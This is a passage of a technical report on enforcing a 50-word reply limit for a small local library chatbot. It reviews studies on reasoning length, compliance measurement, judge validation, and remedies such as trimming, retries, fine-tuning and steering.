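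A model also needs enough room for its private reasoning. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B solved 56.7% of a set of hard problems with its reasoning capped at about 4,000 tokens and 75.7% with no cap. On a second set, removing the cap raised accuracy from 77.8% to 85.7%. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 60% of its accuracy on demanding tasks when researchers steered it into much shorter reasoning. But generating 4,000 tokens would take more than a minute at the laptop speed Liquid AI measured, and few people would wait that long at a library terminal.

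*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that reasoning length matters mainly for questions that a model gets right some of the time. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length, and stayed low on the hardest ones.

Thinking also does little for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on finding the right medical codes for German tumour diagnoses. Thinking often made them less accurate and took more than 100 times as long. This task is more like answering a question about opening hours than solving a maths problem, because it depends mainly on knowing the facts.

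Very long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), R1-Distill-7B got up to 91% of maths problems right when its output was fairly short, but only 24% in the longest tenth of its outputs. The length probably didn't cause most of these errors, since a model tends to write more on problems that are hard for it. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones. Training a model to prefer short responses cut the average response length by 30% to 60% without a significant loss of accuracy, mainly by shortening the wrong answers.

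Thinking seems to help less with false premises. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that reasoning models are better at rejecting false claims that a user states outright, but had no statistical advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises, such as the one about the First Folio. All the reasoning models he names are larger than Mira's size range. Even Magistral Small has 24 billion parameters.

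None of these studies combined private thinking with a strict limit on the visible reply. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) found that thinking barely changed the typical length of the final answer in 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so the prompt still needs its length limit. Thinking also slightly lowered the models' IFEval scores. For Mira, it would probably help most with questions about due dates and fines. A library that gets few such questions can leave thinking off.

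### Making room for corrections and warnings

Suppose a reader asks Mira, "What should I mix with bleach to get mould off my old books?" Bleach damages paper, and some mixtures give off toxic gas, so a brief reply that simply named another cleaning product could be dangerous. A safe answer still fits within the limit:

"Bleach is a bad choice for books because it damages paper, and mixing it with ammonia or vinegar releases toxic gas. Once the books are dry, you can brush the mould off outdoors while wearing a mask. For valuable books, it's best to ask a conservator."

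This has 37 words. The prompt therefore doesn't always need a higher limit, but it should tell the model what to put first:

"Answer in at most 50 words. If the question contains a mistake or the answer needs a safety warning, start with that and leave out less important details."

This version suits a screen that can't show more than 50 words. Starting with the correction keeps the model from naming a product and then basing the rest of the answer on it. The reader also still sees the warning if a token cap cuts off the end of the reply.

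If the 50-word limit is only a preference, the prompt can allow a longer reply for the same purposes:

"Answer in at most 50 words. If you need to correct a mistake or give a safety warning, you may use up to 80 words."

The token cap then has to be above 133 for English. The exception should name specific reasons, because a phrase like "unless more detail is necessary" would let the model go over the limit on almost any question. It is also separate from any exception for readers who ask for a longer answer, since a reader who doesn't know about the danger won't ask about it.

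Neither wording gives the model knowledge it lacks. Mira can reject the question about the First Folio only if the model has information about the collection or replies that it lacks this information. The software can add the relevant catalogue entries to the input, and the prompt can include "If you don't have the information, say so." Such a reply is short enough to fit within the length limit.

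None of these studies tested such exceptions on a small model, so the library should try them with its own questions. It can write pairs of questions that differ only in whether the premise is true, such as "When did the library start lending laptops?" and the same question about telescopes, which it has never lent. Some questions should state the false premise confidently, because in a separate test by Le Jeune and colleagues, 10 of the 17 models rejected false claims less often when the user sounded sure of them. The librarian can then run the questions with no limit, with the plain 50-word limit and with each exception, and check by hand whether the limit makes Mira accept more false premises and whether the exceptions lengthen ordinary answers.

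## Measuring how often the limit holds in use

A librarian's test questions won't cover everything readers will type. The most direct public evidence on how well a 50-word limit holds with real users is from late 2023, when at least half of the replies exceeded the limit.

### Fifty words with real users

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,396 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants picked their own topics, but the instructions steered about two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. In the system prompt, the researchers told each model that it was a conversational assistant, gave it the instruction "Limit your answers to around 50 words," and told it not to mention the limit.

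The 68,371 replies averaged 89 words, with a median of 71. A quarter had 46 words or fewer, and a quarter had 128 or more. The share with 50 words or fewer was therefore between 25% and 50%. "Around 50 words" is looser than Mira's "at most 50 words", so a 55-word reply arguably satisfies it, but a 71-word reply is hard to justify under either wording.

The average would probably have been higher without a token cap. Kirk and colleagues capped replies at 256 tokens, or 200 new tokens for models they ran through Hugging Face. In English, 200 tokens is about 120 to 160 words, so the cap probably cut off many of the longest replies. Some participants complained about answers that ended abruptly. The cap can't have worked every time, though, because the longest reply had 742 words.

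The average also gives extra weight to the models that people liked. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the one with the highest rating wrote all the later replies. Longer answers tended to get higher ratings, by about 2.7 points out of 100 for every extra 100 characters, after accounting for features such as line breaks and refusals, so wordy models probably wrote a disproportionate share of the later replies. Readers may also give higher ratings to replies that break a length limit, which is a reason not to use their ratings to check whether the limit holds.

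Four of the 21 models had about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. The summary of reply lengths pools them with much larger models such as GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the small ones did worse. The conversations are public, so anyone can calculate lengths by model. But Kirk and colleagues chose the models in October 2023, and a library probably wouldn't install any of them today.

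### Newer but less direct evidence

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) tested five newer small models without live users, using questions posted on Reddit's r/AskReddit forum in September 2025. They told the models to answer in under 50 words. All five ran at 4-bit precision in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

| Model | Average words | Lowest possible compliance rate |
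|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 76% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 45% |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 34% |

*Averages over 11,528 questions from Krishnappa and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the averages.*

The minimum compliance rates in the last column follow from the averages. If a share $q$ of the replies has 50 words or more, the average must be at least $50q$, so $q$ can't exceed the average divided by 50. The real compliance rates are probably much higher than these minimums, but the averages alone can't show how much higher. The order of the models is plausible, since Qwen2.5-7B also kept short limits much better than Llama-3.1-8B in LIFEBench.

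These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. People on the forum answered the same questions in 19 words on average, so the questions suit short replies. Each model gave only one answer per question, and Krishnappa and colleagues removed 23% of the questions because at least one model refused to answer or referred to itself as an AI.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, tested current models in longer conversations with simulated users. In the travel-planning part, GPT-6 Luna played travelers with private character descriptions. Some of these characters preferred concise replies or wanted the recommendation first. A judge model gave the assistant full credit for meeting such a preference, half credit for partly meeting it, and none otherwise. On these two brevity preferences, the OpenAI models earned 97.8% of the credit (183 judgments) and the other companies'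 models 77.1% (407 judgments).

Neither percentage measures compliance with a length limit, because the wish for brevity came from the simulated user instead of the operator and the scoring didn't require a particular word count. Because of the half credits, 77.1% could mean the models fully met anywhere from 54% to 77% of the wishes. The travelers also rarely asked for brevity. One character expressed its two brevity wishes in only 13.5% and 2.3% of the cases where they applied.

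The gap between the companies is also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Luna was both the traveler and the judge, and Deng and colleagues can't rule out that it favours OpenAI's models. Those models may also write short replies by default. Before the travelers had expressed any preference, five of the six OpenAI models wrote first replies with median lengths of 43 to 57 words, compared with 69 to 178 for the other companies' models. Every model with a stated size had at least 27 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about Mira.

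Simulated users can also write much longer messages than real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer service agents, the median message was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. If longer questions lead to longer answers, a test with simulated readers could overstate how often Mira exceeds its limit.

### Setting up the measurement

Developers' impressions are too vague to show how often a length limit holds. *Making Small Models Behave*, one developer's account of building a comic-book companion on Qwen2.5-7B, reports that "Be concise" didn't work and that a strict limit of four sentences works "most of the time", which could mean 60% or 95%. A library can measure the rate for its own model much more precisely in a day or two.

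Evaluators should write the counting rule as a short program and compare its results with a hand count of about 20 replies. The program should count only the text the reader sees. Splitting at spaces, as Kirk and colleagues did, counts each dash in a bulleted list as a word, which adds five words to a list of five books.

A reply can meet a word limit because it is empty or was cut off. Some of Kirk and colleagues' models returned empty replies until the researchers set a minimum of 10 tokens. In a language that needs many tokens per word, a reply with a 50-word limit can hit the token cap before its fiftieth word. The software should therefore record whether each reply ended by itself or at the cap, and the report should list empty and cut-off replies separately instead of counting them as successes.

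The log should include **the exact prompt**, meaning the full text the model received after the software applied the chat template and inserted any catalogue entries. It should also include the model file, thinking setting and temperature. Small differences between prompt versions can change what counts as a failure. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a chatbot's transcripts from a trial with its system prompt. The spring 2025 prompt told the chatbot to get at least 15 responses from each user, but the autumn version set no minimum, so a conversation with 12 responses would break the length rule only under the spring version.

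The test should also use the same software that readers use. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), Claude's median reply in the voice tests was 276 words long through the developers' interface and 76 words long through the voice interface.

A library that chose a local model for privacy may not want to store readers' questions. For live conversations, the software can save just the word count, language, turn number, stopping reason and prompt version instead of the text. Staff can keep the full text of their own test conversations, which is enough to check the prompt and sort the questions by type.

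**Sampling by language, turn and question type ensures that less common replies are included.** In *Screen Before You Serve*, 24.3% of customer conversations had only one user message, and the median was three. If the library's conversations are similar, a plain random sample will include few replies from turn ten or later, where drift would show up. It's better to take a fixed number from each group, such as 50 early and 50 late replies in each main language, and to include both requests for more detail and simple factual questions.

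To measure the limit's effect, the same model should also be run with a prompt that leaves out only the words about length and keeps the persona and the language rule. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's tests, every model averaged under 50 words with a 50-word cap and between 181 and 441 words without one, so the cap clearly had a large effect. With questions about opening hours, most replies might be under 50 words even without a cap. If 80% of replies comply without the instruction and 85% with it, the instruction has very little effect.

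In longer conversations, each version has to write all its own replies. If the version without the limit is given earlier short answers, it may copy their length, which would make the instruction's effect look smaller than it is.

Besides the average length, the library should record the compliance rate, the median length and the sizes of the overruns. *Not the Same Protector* has an example of why all of these matter. Gemini's median voice reply had 45 words through the developers' interface and 44 through the voice interface, but the longest of 30 replies had 54 words through the developers' interface and 423 through the voice interface.

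If the software generates a new reply when the first is too long, the log should include both, because the first shows how well the model follows the prompt and the final one is what readers get.

### What 170 out of 200 means

Suppose the library checks one reply from each of 200 randomly chosen conversations, and 170 of the replies have 50 words or fewer. The compliance rate in the sample is 85%. Another 200 conversations would probably give a slightly different rate, so the report should include a range.

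The Wilson interval is a good choice for this. With $n$ replies, a compliance rate of $p$ in the sample and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 170 out of 200, this gives an interval of about 79% to 89%. If the library repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

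A simpler formula, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives almost the same interval here but fails when the rate is near 100%. If all 30 replies in a small test comply, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, even though 30 replies aren't enough to show that Mira never breaks the limit. The Wilson interval for the same test is 89% to 100%.

The range also shows when a difference between two prompts is too small to trust. If one prompt keeps 170 of 200 replies within the limit and another keeps 180 of a separate 200, the second looks five points better, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point worse to 12 points better. Using the same questions for both prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because hard questions then affect both equally. More replies also help, but halving the width of the interval takes four times as many.

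If the library deliberately took extra replies from rare groups, it has to weight the results before reporting one overall rate. Say that 100 of the 200 replies came from the first three turns, where 94 complied, and 100 came from later turns, where 76 did. If 80% of all live replies come in the first three turns, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.76 = 0.904,$$

or about 90% instead of 85%. The separate rates are still worth reporting, because a reader who has a long conversation gets something closer to 76%.

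### Replies from the same conversation

The interval of 79% to 89% assumes that the 200 replies are independent, meaning that one reply's result gives no information about another's. Replies from the same conversation aren't independent, because long replies tend to cluster in certain conversations. If Mira breaks the limit ten times in a row for one reader, those ten failures mostly reflect one difficult conversation.

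Statisticians often estimate the loss of information with a number called the design effect. If each conversation contributes $m$ replies, and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are (from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results), the sample is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. Suppose the 200 replies come from 20 conversations with ten replies each, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The sample is then worth about 54 independent replies, and the interval widens to about 73% to 92%. Nobody has published a value of $\rho$ for length limits in these studies, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

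Researchers who analyse real chats make similar corrections. *Worth the Wait* (2026), a study of how response time affects users, groups its data by visitor and by day to calculate uncertainty. Grouping by visitor matters because one person can start several conversations. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a typical participant in the larger study exchanged more than 100 messages with the chatbot, so two or three such people could dominate a small sample.

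The easiest solution is to check one random reply per conversation, as in the 170-out-of-200 example. This wastes some data and gives short conversations as much weight as long ones. A library that wants to use every reply can calculate the interval with a bootstrap. With 100 conversations, a program would:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the compliance rate over all the replies in them.
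3. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

The program draws whole conversations, so each time it draws one with many failures, it includes all of them. The result is unreliable with only a few conversations, which is why it's better to collect three replies from each of 100 conversations than 30 from each of ten.

### Checking a judge of persona and tone

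To find out whether Mira's replies are friendly, the library can have people read a sample or use a judge model after checking its judgments against people's.

The question for the judge should be as narrow as possible. "Would a reader find this reply rude or cold?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this reply in character?"

Two people should then label the same 100 to 200 replies without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the question is too vague, and no judge model can fix that. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan checked their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, this way on 200 items for each of three tasks. The judge agreed with each person slightly more than the two people agreed with each other on whether a response contained a given argument (scores of 0.90 and 0.89, against 0.85).

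These scores are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters for Mira because most replies will probably be friendly. If people call 90% of the replies friendly, a judge that answers "friendly" every time agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

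The labelled sample therefore needs enough bad replies, even if staff have to write some. The results should also report separately how often the judge rejects good replies and how often it accepts bad ones, since a judge can be much worse in one respect than the other. *SEQUOR*'s judge rejected far more good replies than it accepted bad ones.

The bad replies shouldn't all be obvious. Krishnappa and colleagues gave three judge models both real answers and answers taken from unrelated questions. The judges agreed closely with one another, scoring at least 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. But half of the items were mismatched answers, which are easy to spot, and the judges distinguished only weakly between the five tested models. For Mira, a curt but polite answer is a more useful test than an insult.

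A judge can also favour models related to it. Krishnappa and colleagues avoided this by choosing judges from Microsoft, Google and 01.AI, which had made none of the models they tested. If Mira runs on a Qwen model, the judge should come from another company.

A judge may also rate replies as cold just because they are short. Staff can test for this by writing pairs of equally polite replies, one with 20 words and one with 50, and checking whether the judge consistently rates the longer one as friendlier. If it does, friendliness scores will drop whenever a length limit works, even if the replies are just as friendly.

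### How far over is too far

A 52-word reply and a 150-word reply both break Mira's limit, but a reader would hardly notice the first. In terms of LIFEBench's length deviation, one is 4% too long and the other 200%. Two models can have the same compliance rate and fail in completely different ways, as in this invented example with 200 replies each:

| Length of reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
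| Up to 50 words | 170 | 170 |
| 51 to 55 words | 18 | 4 |
| 56 to 100 words | 9 | 8 |
| More than 100 words | 3 | 18 |

Both models comply 85% of the time. With a tolerance of five words, model A passes 94% of the time and model B passes 87%. Model A mostly misses by a word or two, so asking for 45 words might fix many of its failures. Model B's 18 very long replies are more worrying. They may come from a particular type of question, a late turn or a missing system prompt, and checking the log should reveal which.

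The right tolerance depends on what happens when a reply is too long. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a search platform for digital libraries that relies on the prompt alone to enforce a limit if breaking it would affect only a reader's experience. If a violation would break part of the interface, the platform also enforces the limit in code. By the same logic, the tolerance should be zero if Mira's screen cuts off everything after the fiftieth word, but 10% is reasonable if the library chose 50 words because readers like short answers.

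Averaging over a conversation is more lenient, and usually too lenient for a terminal screen, because a short answer doesn't restore the end of an earlier one that was cut off. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has a judge model rate the conciseness of each turn from 1 to 3 and then averages the ratings, so concise turns can make up for an occasional long one. That may be a fair way to score a whole phone call.

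The library should set the tolerance before it sees the results, because finding many 58-word replies makes it tempting to choose a cutoff of 60. It should also keep the tolerance out of the prompt, since "50 words, or 55 if necessary" gives the model a limit of 55.

Very long replies need their own target, such as "no more than 1% above 100 words", and a sample of 200 is too small to confirm it. If none of $n$ independent replies fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of 1% or less, the library would need about 300 replies, each from a different conversation, with none above 100 words.

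## What to do when the prompt is not enough

Suppose the library has reworded Mira's prompt and attached a reminder to every question, and still only 85% of replies have 50 words or fewer. Software can enforce the limit on whatever the model writes. The library can also change the model, which costs more and doesn't guarantee compliance.

### Cutting off a reply

A token cap is the easiest remedy, since it takes one line in the software's settings. It guarantees a maximum number of tokens, but it can cut a reply off mid-sentence. A cap high enough to fit every compliant reply also lets through some that are too long.

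If thinking mode is on, a model can use up the whole token cap on private reasoning, and the reader sees no reply. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), a study of how to tell which model wrote a text, used a cap of 512 tokens and turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Mira's operator can do the same, or set separate caps for the reasoning and the visible reply.

A more precise method is to count words as the model produces them. For a 50-word limit, the software stops the model at the fifty-first word, finds the last sentence that ends within the limit, and deletes everything after it. If a reply has sentences of 20, 18 and 20 words, the reader sees the first two. This guarantees that the reply stays within the limit and normally leaves complete sentences.

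When trimming, the program may mistake the period in an abbreviation such as "5 p.m." for the end of a sentence. If the first sentence is longer than the limit, trimming leaves nothing to show. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B's one-sentence summaries of video transcripts averaged about 50 words, so "answer in one sentence" is a bad instruction to combine with trimming.

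The most serious problem with trimming is that it may delete the important sentence. If Mira gives the usual Saturday hours and then adds that the library is closed this Saturday, trimming can make a correct reply wrong. This is another reason for the prompt to ask the model to put corrections and warnings first.

How often trimming is needed depends on the model. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, cut off plans at 3,000 words, which shortened 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 plans and none of Gemma 4 31B's.

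In a conversation, the software should save the trimmed reply in the history. Otherwise, the model may copy the length of the original.

### Starting the reply for the model

Prefilling also makes overruns less likely and takes almost no effort. The software writes the first words of the reply, and the model continues from there. For Mira, these words could be "Here is an answer in at most 50 words:", which the software removes before showing the reply.

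Retkowski and Waibel restated the length instruction this way when they asked for 50-word summaries. The share of summaries close to 50 words rose from 75.6% to 79.7%, and the standard deviation of summary length fell from 16.6 words to 4.9. The smaller spread matters more because it means very long summaries became much rarer.

The other change is to lower the temperature. Without prefilling, going from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the standard deviation from 24.2 words to 11.3.

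These figures don't show how often a model would stay within a maximum length. Retkowski and Waibel set a target of 50 words and accepted summaries slightly above or below it. The prefilled summaries averaged 49.6 words, so nearly half were probably over 50.

### Checking and trying again

If a reply is too long, the software can discard it and generate another from the same prompt. With 85% compliance and independent failures, one retry gives

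$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.9775,$$

or 97.75%. A second retry gives 99.7%. The temperature has to be above zero, because otherwise the model will usually write the same reply again.

Long answers cluster on certain questions. Suppose Mira complies 97% of the time on four fifths of questions and 37% of the time on the remaining fifth. Average compliance is 85%, but one retry raises it only to 92% and a second to 95%, because most of the remaining failures come from that last fifth.

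Retkowski and Waibel's results show both patterns. They generated several summaries of each transcript, apparently three, and kept the one closest to the target length. In a separate test, they asked the model to revise any summary that missed that length.

| Target | One summary | Best of three | Best of three if misses were independent | One revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 79.7% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
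| 100 words | 84.0% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 150 words | 55.6% | 83.5% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| 200 words | 26.8% | 53.1% | 60.8% | 57.0% |

*Share of summaries close enough to the target, from Retkowski and Waibel. The fourth column is calculated from the second.*

At 50 words, misses were almost independent from one attempt to the next. At 150 and 200 words, the model tended to write too little, so a new attempt often missed in the same way. If a reader asks Mira what caused the First World War, the model's natural answer is far over the limit, and a second attempt probably will be too.

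Retries therefore need a fallback. *Who's Behind the Text?* allowed three attempts at each text and dropped the item from its dataset if any model still failed. The library can't drop a reader's question, but it can trim the last attempt.

### Asking for a shorter version

The software can send the reply back instead of starting again, with a message such as "This answer has 72 words. Shorten it to at most 50." In the table above, one revision did better than one independent retry would have with a 50-word limit (97.6% against 95.9%) and much better with a 150-word limit (92.6% against 80.3%).

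How well revision with feedback works depends heavily on the model. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to revise a text. After each attempt, a program reported the word count, how many words to add or delete, and which required phrases were missing. Llama 3.1 8B eventually succeeded in 79.4% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 29.6%, Qwen3-8B in 9.6% and Qwen3-4B in 7.1%.

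The texts had to match an exact word count and contain every required phrase, so these models would do much better with a simple maximum. But the models differed, which is a reason not to expect Retkowski and Waibel's results for a Llama model to hold for Qwen.

A model can also be good at revising for length but bad at getting it right the first time. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst upper-limit score of the four small chat models in LIFEBench but was the best small reviser here. When Jiang and colleagues gave two models the same drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama fixed 85.4% of them and GLM only 8.3%.

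In 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word, and 55.4% of these runs ended with three identical drafts. Deleting the earlier drafts from the input made models much more likely to write something new, but few of them finished the task. Among selected runs that had got stuck, final success rose by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5 points to 8.3% for GLM. If Mira's revision is the same as the original, the software should stop asking for revisions and trim the text itself.

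When 85% of first replies comply, allowing one retry adds about 15% to the computation. Only readers whose first reply was too long wait longer. At the laptop speed Liquid AI measured, an 80-word reply takes about two seconds, and revising it to 50 words takes at least another second. Retrying from scratch is a little faster than revising, because the software can stop the first attempt at the fifty-first word.

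Checking also delays replies that comply. Many chatbots show words as the model produces them, but the software can't do this if it might discard the reply. For a 50-word answer, the user sees nothing for about a second.

Neither picking the best of three summaries nor revising them seems to reduce quality. When GPT-4o compared Retkowski and Waibel's summaries with ordinary ones, it chose the best-of-three summaries 50.3% of the time and the revised ones 50.8%.

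### Character limits

These methods help even more when the limit is in characters. Llama-3-8B wrote 269 characters on average when asked for 150, and only 7.0% of its summaries were close enough to count as compliant. When Retkowski and Waibel asked for 24 words instead (150 characters at 6.31 per word), compliance rose to 52.1%. Choosing the best of several attempts raised it to 83.7%, and adding a revision brought it to 90.1%.

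Suppose the library also answers questions by text message. A single standard message holds 160 characters, or 70 if it contains Chinese or many other scripts. In English, a limit of about 20 words in the system prompt leaves some room, but even a model that obeys it 90% of the time isn't reliable enough if the system rejects long messages or charges for an extra one.

### Fine-tuning for tone

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. With open weights, the library can also train its own copy further or alter the model's internal activity as the model generates text. Some companies let customers fine-tune a rented model, but the companies control the method and keep the weights.

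In fine-tuning, a program adjusts the model's weights so that example replies become more likely. A common low-cost method, LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns and the narrow matrices have a width of 32, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, used LoRA to give Llama-3.2-1B a conversational style suitable for a voice assistant. They had a larger model write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles and then rewrite the answers as if speaking. To decide which answers to keep, they used the Flesch reading-ease score:

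$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

A test reply counted as conversational if it scored at least 60, and every training answer scored at least 75. With a detailed system prompt and no fine-tuning, 23.1% of the model's replies passed. After training on 9,000 examples, 97.4% passed, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4.1 mini with the same detailed prompt.

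The formula gives better scores to text with short sentences and short words, so the study shows that fine-tuning can change a measurable style. It provides little evidence about friendliness and none about total length, since a 500-word reply in simple sentences would pass.

Marquardt and Brule also stress that 100 examples can be enough, but for Llama-3.2-1B, only three of the 18 training settings they tried passed 90% with 100 examples, compared with 11 with 1,000. A library should plan on collecting closer to 1,000. The training ran on a single mid-range data-centre GPU, so collecting the examples will probably take more effort than the training. Restack, the company that sponsored the study, sells software for running such models.

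### Training on length limits

Teaching a model to obey a number takes a different kind of data. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, started with pairs of answers to the same question, one of which people had ranked above the other. They added word limits to the questions, and if the better answer was too long for the limit, they swapped the ranking. For example, suppose people preferred a 60-word answer to a 30-word one:

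| Limit in the question | 60-word answer | 30-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Preferred | Rejected |
| 70 words | Preferred | Rejected |
| 40 words | Rejected | Preferred |

The answers are the same in every row, so the model can learn the last row only by taking the limit into account. The ranking stayed the same when the preferred answer was already the shorter one. The researchers made 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 original ones and trained on both sets.

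They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

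Yuan and colleagues tested the result on two sets of questions with maximum word counts, most of them well above 50.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval questions | MT-Bench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0% | 20.0% |
| DPO without length limits | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| DPO with length limits | 3.1% | 10.8% |

*Share of replies over the limit, from Yuan and colleagues.*

The training roughly halved the violations, and the middle row shows that the length data caused the drop. If Mira's failures also halved, compliance would rise from 85% to about 92%, no better than in the retry example with hard questions. The improvement might be smaller in a real prompt. On IFEval's 22 prompts with a maximum word count, whose wording varies more, violations fell from 45.5% to 25.8%. None of these tests put the limit in a system prompt.

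Training only on good examples made models worse at following length instructions. It raised the share of limits that Llama-2-70B-Chat broke from 28.2% to 50.5%, whereas DPO with length limits lowered it to 2.7%. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in smaller models, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error on a test of short lengths from 24 words to 48, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 54. One likely reason is that good examples alone never show the model what counts as too long.

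Marquardt and Brule succeeded with good examples alone, probably because their target style was the same in every reply. Mira's limit never changes either, so a few hundred good answers of at most 50 words might teach the model to be brief by default. None of these studies tested that. Training this way would also make the limit harder to change later, because the trained habit would work against a new number in the prompt.

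The LARFT method uses reinforcement learning. For a reply of $L$ words and a target of $c$, the reward is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right).$$

Training also teaches the model to count the words in its own replies. The average error on the short-length test fell to about 7 words for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama's score on school maths problems dropped from 82.5% to 74.5%. Training used eight high-end GPUs.

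This reward would also be wrong for Mira. An eight-word answer to "When do you close?" would score only 0.16 with a target of 50 words, so the model would learn to pad such answers. When the limit is a maximum, every useful answer at or under it should get the full reward.

### Steering inside the model

*DIAL* (2026), published in October, describes a way to strengthen an instruction while the model writes. The underlying idea is to run the model with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

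$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha} \; p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as ordinary prompting. A higher $\alpha$ strengthens the instruction's effect. Suppose that after 40 words the end token has a probability of 10% without "Keep it short" and 30% with it. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, $\alpha = 2$ raises the probability of stopping to 62%.

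Running the model twice for every token is slow. A small trained add-on avoids this by imitating the result, adjusting the model's activity at one layer while the original weights stay fixed. For Gemma-2-9B, one version of the add-on took about four GPU-hours to train, and the model kept 96–99% of its usual speed. It can also handle instructions it wasn't trained on.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma-2-9B how vaccines work. It wrote 227 words with no length instruction and 40 when the prompt included "Keep it short." When the instruction went only to the add-on, the reply had 144 words at $\alpha = 0.5$, 40 at $\alpha = 1$ and 23 at $\alpha = 2$. Adjusting $\alpha$ is a useful way to control brevity, but a single chosen example can't show how reliable it is, and the instruction didn't specify a word count.

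On IFEval, adding steering to the prompt helped some models and hurt others.

| Model | Prompt only | With steering, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 58.0 | 65.1 | 66.4 |

*Percentage of prompts in which the model kept every rule, with strict scoring, from DIAL.*

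At $\alpha = 2$, Qwen2.5-7B got better at following rules about particular words or positions but worse at following rules about the whole reply, such as its length. An operator who mainly wants to enforce a length limit should start with a low $\alpha$.

Steering also weakens over a conversation. In a ten-turn test, Gemma-2-9B had to keep working a given theme into its answers, and judges scored the theme's presence from 0 to 2. With the instruction only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 to 0.20. With steering at every token, it fell from 1.55 to 0.69. Repeating the instruction in every message worked better than steering alone. It scored 1.27 in the tenth turn, and combining the two scored 1.62.

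The researchers reduced the decline by adding unrelated conversation at the start of half the training examples, which tripled the training time. They didn't test length limits over several turns. For Mira, including a reminder with each question takes far less effort and should come first.

### Choosing a remedy

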